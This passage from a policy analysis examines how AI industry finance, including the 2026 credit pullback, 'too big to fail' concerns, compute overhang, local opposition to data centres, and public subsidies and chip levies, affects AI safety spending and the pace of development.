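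The cost of stopping also depends on whether a developer pauses training or switches off a model already in use. Customers keep their current models during a training pause, but their work may stop within minutes if the developer switches off a model they rely on. Suppose 10,000 businesses would each lose $100,000 a day without the model, or $1 billion a day in total, and a newly discovered flaw has a 2 percent chance each day of causing a $30 billion accident. The expected damage is $600 million a day, so leaving the dangerous model on is cheaper than switching it off. If 6,000 of the businesses could immediately move to another developer's model, switching it off would cost $400 million a day and would be worthwhile.

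A developer's business customers could move to a rival only if the rival had spare chips. Compute has been scarce during the boom, so the rival might not be able to take on thousands of new customers overnight. More data centres would help if someone kept part of the capacity free.

### What a government would rescue

CNAS describes a single company with a monopoly on powerful AI as "the epitome of too big to fail". Society would need it so badly that the company could resist any rule it disliked. The AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* argues that several firms are already moving into that position, because stock indexes depend on them and the government treats AI as a national priority. The institute compares public support for data centres to a bailout.

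In its chapter on the race with China, the AI Now Institute adds that the rivalry makes these firms too strategically important to fail, because they can present any regulation as a threat to the nation. It also reports that OpenAI has threatened to move its business elsewhere if the US government doesn't support it enough. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) likewise calls such firms "too strategic to fail" and blames this status on weak antitrust enforcement and on investors who shape federal policy from inside the government.

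These arguments are stronger about political influence than about bankruptcy. A company can fail while most of what society needs from it survives.

| What a failure would threaten | What a government might have to pay for |
|---|---|
| Service to hospitals, banks and the armed forces | A loan to keep the models running during bankruptcy |
| Staff who operate and protect the models | Salaries until a new owner takes over |
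| Data centres and chips | Nothing, because a new owner can use them |
| Banks and other lenders | Support only if their losses endanger other lenders |
| Shareholders' wealth | Nothing that is needed to keep the service going |

Lenders don't seem to expect a full rescue. If they were sure the government would repay Anthropic's debts, they would lend to the company at close to the government's own rate. Its junior debt yields about 8.5 percent, while ten-year government bonds yielded about 5 percent in September. This gap doesn't rule out a rescue, and it has no bearing on whether officials would hesitate to regulate the company.

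A rescue can give a government great power over a company without making the company safer. In 2009, the US government put about $50 billion into General Motors, took about 61 percent of its shares and forced out its chief executive. Officials then chose to stay out of daily management. While the government owned shares, the company failed to recall cars with a defective ignition switch that some of its engineers had known about for years. It began the recall in February 2014, two months after the government sold its last shares, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

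A government rescuing an AI developer could make its money conditional on access for inspectors and the right to halt training. It would have to know in advance what to ask for, because officials trying to prevent a collapse over a weekend will mostly want the service to continue. If the government became an owner, it would also have a reason to want revenue, to recover its money. A rescue without conditions would weaken its control further, because the company would have learned that nobody is willing to let it close. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* compares the AI boom to the housing bubble before 2008, when policymakers could not see most of the risk. Governments that wait for a crisis to inspect AI developers could miss risks in the same way.

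### Why fewer developers may be easier to control

Having few developers also has safety benefits. In most of the formal models covered earlier, more firms mean a faster race and more risk. Fewer developers are also easier to inspect. If a thorough evaluation takes 20 specialists, three developers need 60 and thirty need 600, which may be more than exist. An agreement among three developers also requires trust between only three pairs of rivals, compared with 435 pairs among thirty. Over a single weekend in September 2026, the heads of three leading companies publicly agreed on the need to slow down.

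CNAS thinks a market with a few strong companies is the most likely outcome and sees advantages in it. Customers can leave a company that abuses its position, and officials can persuade a small group to adopt voluntary rules. In a crowded market, companies may be less willing to pay for safeguards, which reportedly take 5 to 16 percent of the compute used to run leading models. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* also accepts that safety may require some centralised control, but calls on governments to balance this against the benefits of competition.

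Antitrust law is one obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to slow down can look like a cartel. CNAS recommends that the government clarify when AI companies may coordinate on safety. Another obstacle is that a pact among three leaders would protect people only while companies outside it stayed behind. Roytburg reports that the technology analyst Dan Ives expected Meta and other developers to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Models that anyone can download already have about 30 percent of the market, by one estimate that CNAS cites, and cost about 90 percent less to use.

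Because chipmaking is concentrated, a government that controls the sale of advanced chips can enforce a limit on companies that never agreed to it. A developer that can't get those chips can't easily catch up. Concentration in chip supply is probably the most useful kind for oversight, and a supply failure would do the least immediate harm because existing models would keep running. Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers weaken this control as they improve.

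Having only a few AI developers makes inspection easier, but a flaw in one developer's system affects many customers when each customer depends on a single developer. A government could reduce that dependence without adding developers, for example by requiring hospitals and banks to keep a working backup from another developer on another cloud. When the stock market and household spending depend on AI companies, officials become more reluctant to act on what inspectors find, and inspectors gain no extra access in return.

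Cloud companies could help oversee AI developers because they can see how much computing a customer uses and can cut it off. Circular financing weakens their incentive to do so. If Amazon suspected that Anthropic was training a dangerous model and stopped supplying it, Amazon would lose one of its largest customers and damage its own investment.

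## What a bust or a public backlash would do to safety

The AI boom depends on lenders continuing to lend and towns letting companies build. In the autumn of 2026, lenders demanded more interest from the weaker AI borrowers, and voters in nine American states restricted data centres.

### The credit pullback of autumn 2026

A bond's spread is the extra interest it pays over a safe benchmark such as government debt. In September, AI-related companies paid a spread of about 1.15 percentage points, compared with 0.78 for highly rated companies in general, according to KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). Buyers wanted more interest because they already held a lot of AI debt, not because they were worried about defaults. Some were close to their limits on lending to a single company.

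New AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to the most quoted figures from these months. *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* (Mills, 2026) takes them from the *Financial Times*, but UDN's *全球科技業AI相關舉債金額 9月劇減* reports that the data come from the bank Morgan Stanley. They cover both public bonds and private deals. In the American market for highly rated bonds, big technology groups borrowed about $306 billion from January to August and nothing in September.

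Lenders' refusals explain only part of that fall. Morgan Stanley thinks the main reason was that companies had already borrowed so much, although investors were also worried about returns and political opposition to data centres. The fall was also brief. In the last week of October, SpaceX said it had closed $40 billion of debt financing and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, according to Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*. Together, those two deals came to almost three times September's total.

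Weaker borrowers did have trouble. JPMorgan tightened its lending. About $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle campus in New Mexico came under stress after Oracle gave notice that the site couldn't get enough electricity. Firmus, a cloud company backed by Nvidia, shelved a share sale that would have valued it at more than $30 billion. QTS, a data-centre operator owned by the investment firm Blackstone, tried to borrow $800 million but raised about $300 million. Some lenders wanted more interest than Blackstone would pay, and others had no room for more QTS debt, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Junk, Now Investment Grade* (2026), a repost that relies on Bloomberg's reporting.

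The table shows how much spreads rose in the three months to early December, according to a 110-bond analysis in CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. The last column converts each rise into the added cost of borrowing $10 billion.

| Borrower | Median rise in spread | Extra interest a year on $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 points | $15 million |
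| Chipmakers | 0.30 points | $30 million |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 points | $118 million |
| Oracle | 1.78 points | $178 million |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 5.57 points | $557 million |

CoreWeave's unsecured bonds now yield around 17.5 percent. The company says it will avoid more unsecured borrowing through 2027, but it expects to pay only 7 to 7.5 percent on a loan secured by Nvidia chips. The change in spreads has hardly affected the four largest companies. Google and Meta can keep training their own models with money from advertising, while OpenAI rents much of its computing capacity from Oracle and CoreWeave. A longer pullback would therefore favour developers that belong to rich companies, whether or not those developers are the most careful.

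By 2 December AI companies had issued more than $500 billion of debt in 2026, so they can still borrow. Share prices have been volatile. The S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and Nvidia 9.3 percent on 5 November (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). A month later the S&P 500 was almost exactly where it had closed that day, based on figures in The Business Times' *Nasdaq slides as Nvidia, OpenAI fuel fresh AI jitters on Wall Street*.

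OpenAI's revenue may matter more. It was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's target, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* This is one company's disappointing quarter, but a bust could start this way, with customers paying less than the builders expected.

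### How much time a bust would buy

AI development slows when developers can no longer pay for more compute. A fall in share prices isn't enough by itself. Nvidia lost about half its market value in 2022, the year OpenAI trained GPT-4 and released ChatGPT.

The extra time could be valuable. If compute stops growing, the dangerous period in Gan's model of the race lasts 32 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe falls. But that result assumes developers keep 5 percent of their compute for safety research, and a company that has to save money might not.

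Gan assumes that half of all safety learning comes from watching models in use, and that the other half rises roughly with the square root of safety compute. If developers cut the safety share from 5 to 1.25 percent, quartering that compute, learning would slow by only a quarter. In 32 months, researchers would learn as much as they used to learn in 24, which is still a third more than in the 18 months of the boom. If all learning depended on safety compute, however, its pace would halve, and researchers would learn only as much in 32 months as they used to learn in 16. The bust would then leave them knowing less than the boom would have, after people had lived with dangerous models for longer.

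Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. The first probably suits problems that show up in ordinary use, such as a model ignoring instructions, while the second suits hidden behaviour that researchers find only if they look for it.

A shortage of money would also change what developers sell. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that American companies would lay off skilled staff, raise prices and turn from consumers to military contracts, because governments pay reliably. It also predicts that cheaper Chinese models would take much of the market elsewhere and that the two countries' rules would grow further apart. The article assumed that language models had reached a plateau, which the models of 2026 have contradicted, but a debt crisis could still push companies towards military customers. Armed forces may insist on reliable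 models, but they may also want models that do things civilian customers would never ask for, and they may keep the test results secret.

A bust would leave some developers with too little money to be careful. A firm near default has a reason to gamble on an early release, and several firms could be near default at once, with fewer lenders willing to fund a delay.

### Donors who own AI shares

Much of the money for safety research outside the companies comes from people who got rich in technology. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has been one of the largest sources. Anthropic employees also hold shares they could sell to fund donations. Anthropic's $2 billion charge for matching donations gives a rough idea of the scale of such giving, although only part of that money will go to AI safety.

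Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, keeps 60 percent of it in AI shares and gives away 5 percent a year. If AI shares fall by 60 percent and its other investments by 20 percent, it has $5.6 billion left, and its grants drop from $500 million to $280 million. If it had kept only 10 percent of its money in AI shares, it could have given $380 million.

Something similar happened when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its charitable Future Fund had announced more than $130 million of grants and investments in its first few months, some of them for AI safety. The fund's staff resigned, projects lost money they had counted on, and some recipients later paid money back to the bankrupt company's estate.

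Donors can have a good reason to hold AI shares. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares will probably rise, and the donor will have more to give when safety work is most urgent. If progress stalls, the donor will have less to give, but the danger will be lower too. This works well only when share prices follow capability. In a bust caused by too much debt that halved share prices, the donor would lose half the money while the models stayed as dangerous as before. A donor with a fortune in AI shares also stands to lose from any rule that cuts developers' profits, which could influence which projects the donor funds.

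A bust would also make safety work cheaper. Companies that lay off engineers stop bidding up salaries, and compute costs less when fewer people want it. In the example, prices would have to fall by 44 percent for $280 million to buy what $500 million bought before.

### Whom people would believe

Whether a crash in AI share prices is evidence about the danger of AI depends on its cause. If prices fell because new models had stopped improving, anyone who had predicted dangerous systems within two years should admit to a mistake. A crash caused by companies borrowing too much would be no evidence about the danger. Newspapers and politicians are unlikely to draw that distinction carefully, and after either kind of crash many people would conclude that AI had been hype and that those who warned about it had fallen for the hype. Safety laws would then seem somewhat less urgent.

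The companies would also lose influence, because they would have less money for lobbying and a president could no longer take credit for the boom. Legislators sometimes act quickly at such times. The telecom company WorldCom disclosed a huge accounting fraud in June 2002, and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which tightened the rules for company accounts, became law five weeks later. But that law addressed false accounts, the harm that had angered people. After an AI crash, the easiest law to pass would probably be one that protects investors. Safety rules would have a chance mainly if someone had already drafted them.

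British AI research had an earlier loss of confidence. In 1973 the Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's academic science, published a report by the mathematician James Lighthill. He found that no part of the field had made the impact its researchers had promised. One of the main reasons he gave was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with every step of a problem. A program that chooses among 10 moves at each step has 100,000 sequences to consider after five steps and 100 billion billion after 20. Methods that solved small puzzles were therefore useless for realistic problems.

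Public money dried up, and substantial research survived at only a few universities, mainly Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Large-scale support didn't return until 1983, when the government started the £350 million Alvey programme, which covered chips and software as well as AI. By then ministers were worried about Japan's ambitious new computing programme.

Lighthill was largely right about the methods of his time, but the funding cut hit the whole field, including work that later proved useful, and lasted about ten years. Funding returned because of a rival's plans, not because anyone had answered his criticism. If a bust stopped AI spending today, a similar fear of China could restart it before safety researchers had made much use of the break. The parallel is limited because today's developers have millions of customers, while the researchers Lighthill reviewed depended on grants and had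 almost none.

### What the buyers of cheap capacity would get

In the late 1990s, telecom companies spent roughly $500 billion on their networks. By 2001 they were using only a small single-digit percentage of the fibre they had laid in America, and by 2002 the Nasdaq had lost almost 80 percent of its value, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026). Global Crossing, which had laid cables under several oceans, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. An investor from Singapore later bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million, which valued the whole company at about $400 million. The cables kept working throughout, and internet companies grew using cheap bandwidth that the original investors had paid for.

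AI companies would leave less behind than the companies that laid fibre, because fibre lasts for decades, while a chip may be worth running for only two to five years before newer ones make it uneconomic. About two thirds of Alphabet's technical investment goes into equipment that would soon lose its value, and the rest goes into data centres that could be used for other things. New power plants and long-distance transmission lines could also serve other customers, according to *When it all comes crashing down* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but households might have to pay for local lines that nobody needs any more.

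For those few years, computing would be very cheap. If a chip that cost $30,000 sold for $5,000 after a bust, 10,000 of them would cost $50 million instead of $300 million. With cooling, the chips would draw about 14 megawatts and use roughly $10 million of electricity a year. A group of universities could afford that and study larger models than they can today. Mint's *The AI boom now runs on debt* (2026) describes a similar opportunity for India.

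After a bust, a developer without a safety team could also buy second-hand AI chips at low prices, and so could a government that export controls are supposed to keep from buying them. Officials can track a few large shipments from a manufacturer more easily than thousands of second-hand sales by bankrupt cloud companies. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, whom the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites, writes that old chips at fire-sale prices wouldn't let newcomers challenge the technology giants, which can afford the latest hardware. That makes a new competitor at the frontier less likely, but it does little to reduce the risk of misuse, because someone who wants to strip the safeguards from a freely available model doesn't need to compete with those companies.

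### Compute overhang

One of the main safety arguments for spending steadily is that it limits compute overhang, which is available computing capacity not yet used for AI development that would allow a sudden jump once someone used it. Sam Altman made this argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), writing that starting sooner would probably mean a slower transition, with less of an overhang and more time to learn from each step.

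The table shows the largest training run developers could do each year in an invented example. Available compute doubles every year while chip purchases continue.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Largest jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 2 times |
| Training pauses, chip purchases continue | 100 | 100 | 100 | 800 | 8 times |
| Training and chip purchases both pause | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | None |

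If developers stop training larger models for two years but the number of chips keeps growing, the first run after the pause uses eight times as much compute as the last run before it. Testers miss the two steps in between, where they might have found a new danger while it was still small.

The reply is that AI spending creates most of the capacity. Nobody would build data centres on this scale for video streaming or office software. If the pause also stops chip purchases, as in the last row, no overhang builds up, and the stock shrinks as old chips wear out. Critics of Altman's argument said that someone worried about a surplus of chips shouldn't try to create one, and pointed to reports in February 2024 that he wanted to raise as much as $7 trillion for chip production.

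Both sides have a point, because the outcome depends on what stops. A rule that limits training but lets companies keep adding hardware would produce the second row. A credit crisis comes closer to the third, since lenders pay for the chips. Even then there could be a jump, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. If they doubled its efficiency every year, the first training run after three years without new chips would still be equivalent to eight of the old ones.

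A bust could also free capacity that customers were using. Suppose a developer puts 45 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 50 percent into serving customers. If demand halved, a quarter of its chips would be idle. Moving them all to capability research would raise that research's share of compute from 45 to 70 percent. Under Gan's formula, in which development speed rises with the square root of research compute, development would be about 25 percent faster. Moving the idle chips to safety instead would increase safety compute sixfold.

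The developer has already paid for the idle chips, or promised to, so using them for safety research would sacrifice less revenue than at any other time. But a company that had lost half its customers would be desperate for a better product, so a regulator or large investor that wanted the chips used for safety would probably have to insist on it.

### Voters against data centres

Local opposition could slow the boom even if lenders kept lending. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures about data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood in North Dakota, which rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

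The measures vary in scope and length. Trapnell reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) that several Ohio towns banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while others banned all data centres. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can undo it. Some restrictions elsewhere last 180 days.

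These towns aren't typical, since many of the measures reached the ballot because residents already objected to a project. But wider surveys also found majority opposition. In an August Heatmap survey, 75 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities (cited in The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). A University of Pennsylvania poll found opposition above 60 percent (cited in Parekh, *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, 2026). In an Ohio poll, 71 percent favoured a temporary ban on construction.

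People object to data centres mainly for local reasons, including electricity bills, water, noise, farmland and decisions made without them. An organiser in Florida said that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on doors, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), first published by Capital B. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The question combined AI with data centres, so the result doesn't show how many of those voters were thinking about dangerous models.

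### The Texas pause

Texas had welcomed data centres before its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of them on 3 August 2026. The same day ERCOT, which runs the state's electricity grid, suspended its first group study of large new users and stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott had the state's environmental regulator halt their permits.

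Regulators were issuing permits again by 16 November, and SpaceX soon received one for a $24 billion project. But as of 28 November nobody had found a public notice ending the grid pause, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December.

The pause affects fewer real projects than you would expect from the total connection requests. By August, companies had asked to connect more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. The head of the state's utility commission said in June that much of the load would never come, and in September ERCOT excluded 373 projects totaling 302 gigawatts from its first study.

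Abbott's orders deal with the grid, household electricity bills and water. He wants data centres to pay for their own power lines, report their water use and, if the legislature agrees, keep a minimum distance from homes, as Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains. None of this affects how a developer tests a model. Despite the pause, Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, in November. She has promised a moratorium until legislators write stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

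### From anger to safety rules

So far, anger about data centres has led to restrictions on building them but almost none on the models inside. This is unsurprising, because a town council can refuse a building permit but has no authority over a training run.

Safety rules have come from people worried about the models themselves rather than from disputes about water. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The White House accord on outside audits came 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown.

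One backlash can produce both kinds of restriction, as happened with nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American regulators tightened requirements for operator training and control rooms, and before the end of the year the industry had founded an institute in which operators inspect one another's plants. Utilities also cancelled many planned reactors. The response included safety rules because people were afraid of the reactors. A backlash against AI might also lead to safety rules if an accident caused it, but not if the cause was noise from data-center cooling systems.

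Politicians can try to connect local opposition to data centres with AI safety. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on data centres in December 2025, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI. A moratorium that ended only when developers met a safety standard would turn this opposition into pressure for testing. California set a similar condition in 1976, when it barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. No new plant has started construction there since, so such a condition can easily become a permanent ban. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, thinks a nationwide pause on data centres is unlikely and expects any federal AI law to come slowly.

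Limits on building data centres could still improve safety by slowing the growth of compute. The bank UBS estimates that pauses could put at risk around 30 percent of the data-centre capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The effect on the pace of AI would be smaller, because the 30 percent applies only to new capacity. If total capacity would otherwise have grown from 100 to 150 that year, it would reach 135, or 10 percent less. Under Gan's square-root relationship between compute and research speed, research would slow by about 5 percent.

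Some of the lost capacity would also appear elsewhere, in states or countries with fewer objections and perhaps weaker security. The owners of existing data centres would gain, because local bans protect them from new competition and let them charge higher rents. A small safety institute that rents its compute would find those rents harder to afford than Google or Meta, which own their data centres.

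## Public money and rules that steer spending toward safety

National governments were paying for more computing capacity while American towns were voting to keep data centres out. Governments also fund some safety work, and they can ask for safety in return for grants and permits.

### What governments pay for

Most public money for AI pays for general capacity, such as chip factories and supercomputers. Some goes to armed forces and to programmes meant to beat a rival country. A few governments fund their own models, and a very small share of the money goes to bodies that test models or study how to make them safe. The table gives official figures, and their year, for one capacity programme and one safety body in each place. Later budgets may differ.

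| | Capacity programme | Safety body |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $39 billion of incentives for chip factories under the CHIPS Act (2022) | Up to $10 million for what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2024) |
| European Union | €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large AI data centres (2025) | About €9 million for outside help with testing models, bought by the AI Office (2025) |
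| United Kingdom | Up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030 (2025) | £66 million a year for the AI Security Institute (2025) |
| China | 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, for a national AI investment fund (2025) | No published budget for the China AI Safety and Development Association |

If Britain spreads its £2 billion over five years, it will spend about six times as much on capacity as on its safety institute. Spread the same way, the American chip money comes to nearly $8 billion a year, about 800 times what Congress set aside for the safety body. The comparison is rough, because the CHIPS Act also supports factories that make chips for cars, and other American agencies fund some safety research. The European fund relies partly on private investors. Britain gives its institute priority on public computers, so some of its capacity money also helps safety.

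The three safety figures add up to roughly $110 million. Anthropic alone probably spent more than that on safety compute in one quarter of 2026, by the estimate given earlier. The capacity programmes are also small next to private spending, since their $39 billion total is about 5 percent of what the four largest American companies plan to invest in 2026. Governments probably have more influence through taxes and permits. Ramzanali (2026) writes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that preferential tax policies pay for part of the boom.

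Military programmes are harder to classify. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, and some of that money will go toward making them reliable. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, part of a US defence law, sets up a steering committee on advanced AI. The committee must consider how people could override such systems and how to defend against an adversary's. A report is due by 31 January 2027.

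People who favour national programmes argue that a lead over China is itself good for safety. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. This is plausible if the United States uses the time for safety work. But the Chinese government can't know in advance that the United States will do so, and may respond to the spending by speeding up its own AI development.

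### Choosing whom to subsidise

General capacity makes compute cheaper for everyone, which can raise or lower safety depending on how quickly safety gets harder as models improve. A government could instead subsidize compute for one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy makes the probability of disaster as small as the government likes, while a small one can make disaster more likely.

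The table applies their formulas to an invented case. Two identical developers each start with a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. Doubling a system's performance cuts its odds of being safe to a quarter of what they were, unless the developer adds safety compute. A disaster costs each developer a quarter of the prize's value.

| What the subsidised developer pays for compute | Its chance of winning | Probability of disaster |
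|---|---|---|
| Same price as its rival | 50% | 19.0% |
| Half | 55% | 19.7% |
| A quarter | 60% | 20.1% |
| 5 percent | 70% | 19.4% |
| 0.4 percent | 80% | 16.4% |

When compute is half price, the developer buys more of it for both performance and safety. In this example, the extra performance does more harm than the extra safety compute can undo. The developer's rival is still close enough to win, and it also becomes slightly less safe.

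When compute is almost free, the subsidised developer is so far ahead that more performance hardly improves its chances of winning. It also has more to lose from a disaster, so it puts its compute into safety. The rival has little to gain from competing, so it builds a weaker, less dangerous system.

However, the subsidy may have to be enormous. In the example, the risk falls back to its starting level only once the developer pays about 3 percent of its rival's price. Other assumptions would give a different figure, but in this example a government that could afford only a 50 percent discount would do better to offer nothing. Jensen and colleagues add that their result depends on developers wanting performance only to win. A company that wanted powerful AI as soon as possible, with or without rivals, would use some of the free compute to get it. A subsidy that leaves everyone else unable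 to compete also creates a private monopoly, which may later resist the government that paid for it.

Governments might prefer to support the developer that is already strongest, or the one that seems most careful. In the model, supporting the strongest makes sense when gains in performance reduce safety by a fairly large amount, because a wider gap relieves the pressure on the leader. If they reduce safety even more, a moderate subsidy to any developer makes things worse. If they reduce it only a little, and any developer could cause a disaster, it is better to support the weaker one. Both developers are then willing to invest in safety, but the weaker one starts to skimp on safety if it falls further behind.

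Supporting the more careful developer often backfires when that developer is only somewhat more careful than its rival. Suppose one developer expects a disaster to do it twice as much harm as its rival expects to suffer. If the government subsidises the careful developer, the careless one falls behind and neglects safety to catch up. The careful developer may not be able to add enough safety to compensate. If the careless one gets the subsidy instead, it has a lead and therefore room to slow down, while the careful one won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

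This changes when the difference is extreme. A developer that thinks safety is trivially easy will put nearly all of a subsidy into performance, so the government should help its rival. Jensen and colleagues find that this holds reliably only if the winner alone can cause a disaster. Officials would struggle to tell how large the difference is, because every company applying for a subsidy will say it is much more careful than the others.

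### A cautious public developer

Jensen and colleagues note that these results do not apply to a developer that cares only about safety. No company fits that description, but a government could try to create such a developer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, it could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to take more care. A private company that convincingly commits to slower and safer work should also lead its competitors to slow down.

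A firm can be careful when it would still have good prospects if nobody reached AGI today. A slower rival improves those prospects because the firm has more time to win and faces less danger if it loses, though a new rival may worsen them.

The table again uses the invented race between two firms with large budgets, each putting about 60 percent of its resources into speed. The cautious developer has the same budget as a private firm but puts 30 percent into speed.

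| | Risk if a private firm wins | Risk whoever wins | Average wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two private firms | 8.9% | 8.9% | 4.2 years |
| One of the two becomes cautious | 7.7% | 5.8% | 5.8 years |
| A cautious public developer joins them | 9.4% | 8.0% | 3.3 years |
| A third ordinary competitor joins them | 10.3% | 10.3% | 2.6 years |

Here, with two private firms, the public developer slows one only if it replaces the other, for example because the government buys that firm. If it joins as a third competitor, the private firms hurry a little more because they are now less likely to win. The overall risk still falls, because the safest developer may win, but AGI also arrives sooner. With eight private firms, a cautious newcomer slows the others, because they expect AGI to leave them worse off anyway, but less so if a careful developer builds it. However, their risk falls only from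 12.6 to 12.5 percent.

If the public developer behaves like the other developers, it is just another competitor, as in the last row. This would probably happen if a government set up the project to beat another country. It might also happen to a project that started out cautious, because a new administration could change its instructions.

A public developer also has to be good enough to win, or private firms will ignore it. UChicago Harris says Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach. Swiss universities released an open model called Apertus in 2025, with up to 70 billion parameters. Researchers can study it more freely than a commercial model, but it is too far behind the frontier to affect other developers' pace. Matching Anthropic's rate of compute spending in the second quarter of 2026 would cost about $22 billion a year, around 250 times the budget of Britain's safety institute.

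### Safety conditions on grants and permits

Governments that don't want to build AI themselves can still change how fast it develops, what share of resources goes to safety, or who pays for safety. Most policies mainly affect one of these.

| Instrument | Pace | Safety's share of resources | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on grants and permits | Slower only if the conditions limit it | Higher at developers that accept | Developers, in return for a public benefit |
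| 1 percent levy on chips | Almost unchanged | Higher across the field | Chip buyers and their customers |
| Compulsory insurance | Slower where haste raises the premium | Higher if insurers check | Developers and their insurers |
| White House accord | Unchanged | Possibly higher | Developers |

Companies accept conditions when they want something badly enough. The CHIPS Act bars recipients from significantly expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, and the government can take its money back if they do. A similar clause could require outside testing, protection against theft, or a minimum amount of compute for safety research. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying compute discounts for developers that commit to a given level of safety, which might avoid some of the problems with unconditional subsidies.

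Fast approval may be a better incentive than cash. It would cost the government little, and the Carnegie estimate of the cost of delay implies that approval three months sooner would be worth nearly $140 million to the owner of a 100-megawatt data centre. That is more than the yearly budget of any safety body in the table.

The main objection to making safety tests a condition of data-centre permits is that builders can go elsewhere. If Texas demanded the tests and Oklahoma didn't, Oklahoma would get the data centres and the models would be no safer. National rules would solve that problem within a country but not between countries. The company that trains the models often doesn't own the data centre, so the conditions would have to bind every tenant for as long as the building is in use, which a permit can't do if officials check it only once, before construction.

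### A levy on chips

A 1 percent levy on about $725 billion of planned investment would raise $7.25 billion a year, roughly 80 times the budget of Britain's institute. But not all of that investment goes on chips. If 65 percent goes to servers and networking equipment, as at Alphabet, the levy would raise about $4.7 billion. Either sum is tiny compared with the amounts in Jones's analysis of optimal spending.

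A levy this small would hardly slow anyone. If developers kept their budgets and bought 1 percent less compute, the dangerous period in Gan's model of the race would last about two days longer than the original 18 months. Even a 25 percent levy, which would cut purchases by a fifth, would add only about 1.3 months, because compute keeps doubling every six months. The levy is therefore mainly a way to pay for safety research. It also makes chips more expensive for safety researchers and for hospitals that use existing models. According to Äripäev's *Eesti teadlased* (2026), two Estonian AI professors, Meelis Kull and Tanel Tammet, want to slow the most capable systems without limiting the use of AI, and Tammet has proposed a chip tax. A tax on all AI chips would affect both unless it exempted some buyers.

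A safety levy on chips should be fairly easy to collect, since a few companies design most of them. But Google designs many of its own chips instead of buying them at a market price, so tax officials would have to assign them a value. Ramzanali's list includes a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. In January 2026, the United States imposed a 25 percent tariff on some advanced chips but exempted those meant for American data centres, the chips a safety levy would most need to cover.

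Safety bodies probably couldn't spend $7.25 billion well at first. If a researcher costs $1 million a year including compute and support staff, that would pay for 7,250 researchers. An informal count by Stephen McAleese found about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety in 2025. A government could save most of the money until the field had grown, but Gan's results favour early safety work, so money that arrives after the dangerous period is of little use. The government could spend some of it sooner on buying compute, training newcomers and repairing software.

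Legislators may also prefer to spend the money on something else. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and spend the revenue on housing, infrastructure, child care and care for the elderly. Safety research has fewer voters behind it than any of these, so the law would need to reserve a levy's revenue for safety.

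Foreign competition is a weaker argument against a 1 percent levy than against a large one. Few companies would move a data centre abroad to save 1 percent on chips, but some would to save 25 percent.

### Compulsory insurance

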